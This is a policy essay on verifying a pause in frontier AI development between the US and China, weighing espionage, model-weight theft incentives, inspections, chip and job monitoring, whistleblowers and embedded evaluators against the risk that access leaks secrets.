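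A government that suspects secret progress could use a copy of its rival's best model to find out what the developer had been holding back and, if the developer had been cheating, to catch up. Monitoring can uncover hidden progress with far fewer resources, and a reassuring result makes catching up less urgent.

However, a good model is worth stealing whether or not its developer has kept its promise to pause, because the thief can use it for research, business or war. A genuine pause would even make the theft more worthwhile, since the stolen model would remain one of the best in the world until the pause ended, whereas in a race newer models would soon overtake it. Monitoring may also make theft easier, because people and devices that can observe a developer's work may be able to reach its weights.

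### Why states put up with spies

Christopher Baker (2003) made a general argument for tolerating spies in *Tolerance of International Espionage*. (He is not the Mauricio Baker who studies AI verification.) He argued that international law neither endorses nor prohibits peacetime espionage, and that states leave its legal status uncertain because spying helps them cooperate.

He begins with the weaknesses of formal inspection. Inspectors often come on a schedule, so the inspected state can prepare for them. Satellites cannot see inside buildings, and India once hid its preparations for a nuclear test because it knew when satellites would pass overhead. A government with only these tools might refuse to sign an agreement. If it also has spies, it can accept weak inspections and do the rest of the checking secretly. Weak inspections are also easier to get past opponents at home. When the spies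 confirm what the other side has declared, trust grows and the next agreement becomes easier.

On this view, a developer that has paused benefits from foreign spying, because a rival that can verify the pause for itself is more likely to pause too without demanding access to every laboratory.

The argument is plausible, but Christopher Baker supported it with few cases, and one of them fits it poorly. He suggested that better espionage might have exposed North Korea's secret nuclear work years before 2002, while a peaceful settlement was still possible. American intelligence found evidence of secret uranium enrichment in 2002, and the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea collapsed after American diplomats presented the evidence that October. A simpler explanation for the tolerance of spying is that every large state spies and none can stop the others.

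Lawyers disagree about how far international law tolerates espionage. Terry (2020) argued that peacetime espionage is usually "clearly unlawful", whatever methods the spies use. Steven Ratner of the University of Michigan takes a position closer to Christopher Baker's. According to Michigan Law, he notes that international law explicitly allows some spying, such as checking that states obey treaties, and leaves considerable room for routine espionage. The 1972 non-interference clauses allowed that kind of treaty checking, but they protected sensors, not agents, and a government that accepts espionage as routine may still imprison every spy it catches.

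Christopher Baker was also writing about weapons that spies could count but not steal. His argument is strongest when spies learn only whether a rival is complying, and a state cannot convincingly promise that its spies will limit themselves to that.

### When theft pays

A simple calculation can combine the arguments for and against. Let A be the value of the stolen model to the rival if the pause is genuine, and let p be the probability, in the rival's opinion, that the developer is cheating. Let L be the loss that a stolen copy would avert if there is cheating, and C the cost of the theft, including the risk of getting caught. The rival steals the weights if

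A + pL > C

Suppose A is 40, L is 100 and C is 60, in invented units. If p is 0.3, as in the earlier example, the theft is worth 40 + 30 = 70, which is more than C, so the rival steals the weights. Without the suspicion, the theft would be worth 40, which is less than C, and the rival would not steal them.

If the developer tolerates the two monitoring sources from that example and neither raises an alarm, p falls to about 0.06. In that case the theft is worth about 46, and the rival does not steal the weights. If either source raises an alarm, p rises to about 0.72 and the theft is worth 112. A developer that has actually paused will still set off at least one alarm 14.5% of the time.

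The table gives the rival's net gain from stealing, A + pL − C, for this case and three others. The rival steals when this gain is positive.

| Rival's situation | No monitoring | Both sources silent | An alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above (A = 40, C = 60) | +10 | −14 | +52 |
| The model is worth more to it (A = 70) | +40 | +16 | +82 |
| Monitoring makes theft easier (C falls from 60 to 45) | +10 | +1 | +67 |
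| The model is worth little to it (A = 10) | −20 | −44 | +22 |

In the first case, monitoring cuts an honest developer's risk of theft from 100% to 14.5%. In the second, the rival wants the model so much that it would steal it even if it were sure the pause was genuine. In the third, the monitors learn enough about the developer's defences to cancel the benefit of reassuring the rival.

The last row could describe a rival that already has a model nearly as good. It would not steal on suspicion alone, so monitoring can only hurt an honest developer, by raising a false alarm. The same happens with a more trusting rival. If A is 40 but p starts at 0.15, the theft is worth 55 and the rival does nothing. An alarm raises p to about 0.52, and the rival then steals. Monitoring therefore gives an honest developer that would otherwise be safe a 14.5% chance of losing its weights.

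Monitoring therefore lowers the rival's suspicion of most developers but greatly raises its suspicion of the rest. Before the reports arrive, the rival should expect p to stay at 0.3 on average. Monitoring protects honest developers only if suspicion was already high enough to cause thefts and a lack of incriminating reports is enough to prevent them.

Monitoring can lower suspicion overall if it also deters cheating. If developers expected detection and fewer than about 4% of pauses were false, a single alarm would leave p below 0.2, the level at which theft becomes worthwhile in the first case. A clean record also limits suspicion. If neither source raises an alarm in two independent rounds of checks, an alarm in the third raises p to only about 0.05, assuming that a developer that starts honest stays honest.

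These results depend on treating the theft as a single event. A cheating developer would keep improving its model, so a thief might have to steal the weights again every few months to keep up, which would reduce L or raise C. Exposure might also harm the thief more during a joint pause that it wanted to last, because the other side could respond by ending the pause.

### Transparency against security

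Monitoring deters cheating only if it has a good chance of catching it, but the access this requires may also help an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off. They wanted to explain why states spend so much on arms when agreed limits could leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because an honest state could open every relevant building to inspectors. States refuse to do so because inspectors would also see other things.

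In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the watched state keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal creates, which the watcher can offer to reward compliance and withdraw to punish cheating. G is what the watched state gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

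Suppose S is 40, G is 100 and k is 2. An 11% chance of detection is enough if λ is 0.1, but the watcher needs about 92% if λ is 0.4. Faster breakout requires much more intrusive monitoring, and automated research would probably make an AI breakout faster. The model also assumes that a successful cheater reveals its new strength to bargain with it. A developer might prefer to hide a better AI model and use it to build the next one, which would require even better detection.

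The watched state also needs to limit access so that the watcher doesn't learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of access within that limit is still enough for the watcher.

Coe and Vaynman tested this against negotiations from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could report on ships that took years to build in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship "from one source or another". Those powers failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also produce. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain opposed them, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were.

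The naval treaties are perhaps the best historical example of espionage taking the place of inspections. But a spy at a shipyard could confirm that no battleship was under construction without getting near anything that would let his country build one more cheaply.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed UNSCOM's weapons inspectors mainly because inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service would have helped the United States overthrow him. They reject the explanation Saddam later gave his interrogator, that he wanted to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons.

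The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a more encouraging case. American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that the United States could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed less access. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The limited access probably let some violations go unseen, but both governments judged that the inspections would catch enough.

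AI developers face a more severe version of the trade-off. In these historical cases the leaked information would have helped an enemy to fight or to plan a coup, but a leak from an AI laboratory could give the enemy the model itself. In the first case of the theft calculation, access would only have to lower the cost of theft from 60 to below about 46 to make stealing worthwhile, even after both sources had stayed silent.

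Coe and Vaynman's model has no false alarms. They acknowledge that a deal is harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely, because a state may be punished even if it complies.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, extended the argument to how new technology would change the trade-off. She argued that improvements in monitoring do not always make arms control easier, because they can also make espionage more effective. She would assess any new technology by how much it helps a state monitor others unilaterally, whether it lets the watched side demonstrate control over the information collected, and how it affects concealment.

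Control over information is the hardest of these for an AI developer. A satellite image reveals a fairly predictable set of facts about a building, but an inspector with a login may see almost anything. Daley turned Vaynman's idea into a design requirement he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring system should separate information about compliance from everything else, without relying on inspectors' promises to ignore what they see. The monitored side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

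One concern is that fear of spying and demands for access could reinforce each other. A developer that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the developer more afraid. Better data analysis can speed this up because, although it finds more cheating, it also extracts more secrets from data that looks harmless. The developer must also consider what its rival could learn in five years from records stored today.

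Some evidence would pass Daley's test better than other evidence. The table compares several kinds.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | What it gives away | Exposes weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of chips at a site | How large a training run could be | National computing capacity | No |
| Slow network links between chips | Whether the site can do large-scale training | Little | No |
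| Log showing only the type and size of each job | Whether large training runs have taken place | The pace of work | No |
| Digital fingerprint of a model | Whether a declared model has changed | Almost nothing | No |
| Code and experiment records | Whether capability research has stopped | The developer's methods | Not directly, but they would help a rival to build its own model |
| Saved copies of a model | How far training has gone | The model itself | Yes |

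The slow links are the nearest equivalent to the sensor at the missile factory. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre with slow enough cables could serve customers but not train a large model efficiently, because training needs much more communication between chips. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code. Better methods of training over slow links would weaken this check, which is partly why the draft treaty would ban research on such methods.

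A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, such as one containing a model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, but changing even one weight would change it. A developer could give a rival the fingerprint of its withheld model at the start of a pause and show a month later that the model had not changed. This would not prove that the developer had no other model, so the rival would also have to check the total amount of computing the developer used.

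Engineers are trying to combine such pieces. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that future systems might prove, such as that certain chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular model which has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code. The monitored side would keep its weights, training data and customers' data secret. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an interest in the method's success. The work its article describes is at an early stage, and its pilot runs on one rack of Nvidia chips.

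The pilot uses recomputation, which repeats some of the work on another machine to check whether the results match. The second machine needs a copy of the model, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. The developer would want to keep that machine at home, while the rival would want proof that the developer had not tampered with it. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its test system and publish any failures. This is the right kind of evidence, but success on a few racks would not establish that the method works against a government at a site with 100,000 chips.

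Daley is cautious for similar reasons. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks no one has proved that a whole monitoring system could do this against a hostile state. An intelligence service could still combine the output of even a perfectly filtered channel with satellite pictures and hiring records.

The separation also works much better for some promises than for others. A rival can check a limit on large training runs from the number of chips, how they are connected and the size of the jobs they run, without seeing the model. To check a promise to stop capability research, it needs to know what an experiment was for, and a description of that purpose is itself valuable. A promise about internal use of a withheld model falls in between. A fingerprint could show which model was running, but only a record of its tasks would show whether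 it was designing a successor.

### What a paused developer could accept

Several proposals would give a rival official evidence to replace some of what it now has to get by spying. They differ most in whose consent they need.

| Form of monitoring | Who must consent | What could leak | Would a rival trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing under a non-interference clause | The watched government, which promises not to obstruct it | Capacity and construction plans | Yes for buildings; little for research |
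| Protected whistleblowers | The watched government, which promises not to punish them | Whatever they know or take with them | Accusations more than silence |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Methods and plans, to the evaluators | Only if it trusts the evaluators |
| Inspection of the whole laboratory | Both governments, and in practice the developers | Code, messages and methods | Largely, at known sites |
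| The draft treaty's mixed system | Both governments | Varies by site; staff knowledge | Largely, except at sensitive sites |

#### Remote sensing

Remote sensing would be the easiest form of monitoring to accept, since satellites already photograph data centres and their pictures contain no weights. A non-interference clause would add a promise not to hide construction or disguise a site's power use. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, outlines an arrangement for nuclear weapons that uses remote sensing instead of on-site inspectors. It accepts that some uncertainty would remain, but argues that the arrangement would be easier to negotiate and would make deception more expensive.

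A country that paused alone could offer similar help without a treaty. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) uses the term "demonstrative verification" for a state's own efforts to prove its compliance, using open data and monitoring tools that anyone can use. A government could, for example, publish the power supplied to its largest data centres. The rival might still wonder which data centres were missing from the list, so it would want to compare the figures with its own satellite images.

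#### Whistleblowers

Protecting whistleblowers could expose activities that satellites cannot see, but the monitored government would have to make an unusual concession. It might most easily accept a narrow rule that let employees tell a joint body that a promise had been broken and where to look, but withdrew their protection if they took code or weights. This would keep most secrets inside the country.

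A rival would have good reason to investigate an accusation from an engineer who had risked their career to make it. It would learn much less from a lack of accusations, especially in a country where employees doubted that they would be protected. A mistaken or malicious report could also harm a developer, so the joint body would need some way to check reports before the rival acted on them.

#### Embedded evaluators

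Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. Outside organisations such as METR would have continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

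This would be much stronger evidence for the American public than a company's own statement. But the proposal was not mainly meant to reassure China, and Beijing might not trust an American organisation working inside an American company, particularly one with reported ties to the National Security Agency. Evaluators from a neutral country would have more credibility abroad. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle avoid their trade-off if it reported only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it, as happened with UNSCOM.

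#### Inspection of the whole laboratory

The most open proposal came from Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's frontier companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, and see how the company used its chips, but could not change anything. They could question staff, visit data centres and use AI agents to search the records.

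This would check promises that chip counts cannot. Inspectors could identify the jobs using the most computing power and find out whether they were capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision. Companies already keep most of the necessary records for their own purposes, so Choussat and Khoja think inspections could begin without new technology.

They answer the objection about secrets by claiming that little secrecy is left to protect. Staff move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and a state can bribe or coerce insiders or break into the networks. A country that refused inspection and raced ahead would therefore soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

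There is some truth in this, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that monitoring would prevent theft. If theft is already easy, C is low, and a rival that values the model will steal it whatever the inspectors report. The claim is also more convincing for ideas than for weights. An engineer can carry an idea to a new job in his head, but a frontier model's weights are a huge file that a developer can keep on a few machines and stop from leaving. Inspectors could read a work log without having a copy of that file. Whole-laboratory inspection would be considerably safer if it excluded the weights, though inspectors would still learn a lot about the systems that hold them.

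Their proposal can also resolve alarms. In the first case above, an alarm raised p to 0.72 and made the rival steal. Suppose the alarm instead led to an inspection that would catch 95% of cheats and clear every honest developer. If the inspectors found nothing, p would fall to about 0.12, and the rival would have no reason to steal. Occasional access after an alarm might therefore provide much of the benefit of permanent access, with less exposure. The inspectors would have to arrive within days, before the rival decided to act.

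#### The draft treaty

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues combines several of these methods. It would support separate US and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither country would have to rely on the joint organisation's word. Each could interview the other's researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present if that country wished. Each could also place auditors in selected organisations, such as former AI research companies. The joint organisation could track where researchers with the relevant skills worked.

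Interviews would replace some of the work of recruited agents, because an intelligence officer would no longer have to find and pay an engineer to ask what the company was doing. However, an engineer whose government was listening might be afraid to answer honestly. Each intelligence service would also learn from the interviews who knew the most, which could help it choose whom to recruit later.

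To protect secrets, the draft limits inspectors to the information they need and varies the checks from site to site. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues recognise that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to sign, but a suspicious rival would see those data centres as the obvious places to cheat and would probably keep spying on them.

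Until better technology exists, the draft would also require that inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips or that the chips be switched off. This is an uncomfortable choice for a developer that stores its withheld model at the same site. The developer could move the weights before the inspectors arrived, but would then have to prove that nobody was using them at the new location.

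The United States and China have no agreement on any of these forms of monitoring. As a modest start, IFP recommended that the two governments use their existing AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft shared guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

### Permanent second place

These arrangements mainly affect p, the rival's suspicion, but A may matter more for China. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten trade cuts, which they call "throttling", to give China more reason to accept limits that bind both countries.

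If Salib is right about China's view, a joint pause could increase the motive for theft even while both countries kept their promises. A country that is behind can normally catch up by training better models, but if an agreement forbids that, copying the leader's weights becomes one of the few ways left. Running the stolen model is only inference, so monitors who watched for training could report full compliance while the country that was behind caught up.

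Such a threat could make China more willing to sign, and a threatened penalty for theft would raise C. But pressure would not reduce the value of the leader's model to China, and might increase it if China expected the pressure to continue. Lowering A would require some concession on the lead. The United States could offer licensed use of its models under a joint pause, or agree to a common limit that let China catch up before both stopped. Licensing would leave China dependent on American companies, and a common limit would require Washington to give up an advantage that many of its officials consider essential.

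The incentive is different if China pauses and the United States is the suspicious rival. As long as American models are better, the United States has less to gain from stealing a Chinese one (see the last row of the theft table). Its main motive would then be fear of a hidden breakthrough. Credible monitoring could keep that fear low, but a false alarm could provoke a theft.

### Sparing the observer and stopping the thief

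A developer's security staff might try to leave a rival some ways to learn about compliance while defending the weights much more strongly. If better security raised C from 60 to 115 in the first case, the rival would not steal even after an alarm. The developer could keep its compliance records on a separate system, so that anyone who reached them would be no closer to the weights. To show that the extra security was not hiding a secret project, it could let observers see how the system was arranged without giving them access to it.

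The two governments could also agree on which acts to forbid. Applying the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi meant judging the thief's purpose. A ban on copying model weights for any purpose would make that judgment unnecessary. A government could still deny responsibility for a theft, but it could not excuse the theft as a check on the pause.

Sparing individual spies would be much harder. When a security team finds an intruder in its network, it cannot safely wait to see whether the intruder copies a training schedule or the weights. The same is true of a recruited engineer with access to both. If observers were punished less severely, thieves would also have a strong incentive to claim to be observers.

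Toleration would also make a human source less credible. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its engineers is reporting to a foreign service, but leaves the engineer in place because the pause is genuine and the reports are helpful. If the foreign service finds out, it will wonder whether the developer has been controlling what the engineer sees. The reports will then be little more credible than the developer's own statements. Satellite pictures lose less credibility when the watched side knows about them, because an empty building site is hard to fake.

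Official access is therefore a better way to tolerate verification than lenient treatment of spies. It would also make an intruder's motive somewhat easier to judge, because a rival with a good legal way to check the pause would have less need to break in to check it. Some rivals would still break in. As Christopher Baker argued, states use espionage to confirm that official assurances are true, and a government that received a developer's logs every month might still send someone to find out whether the logs were genuine.
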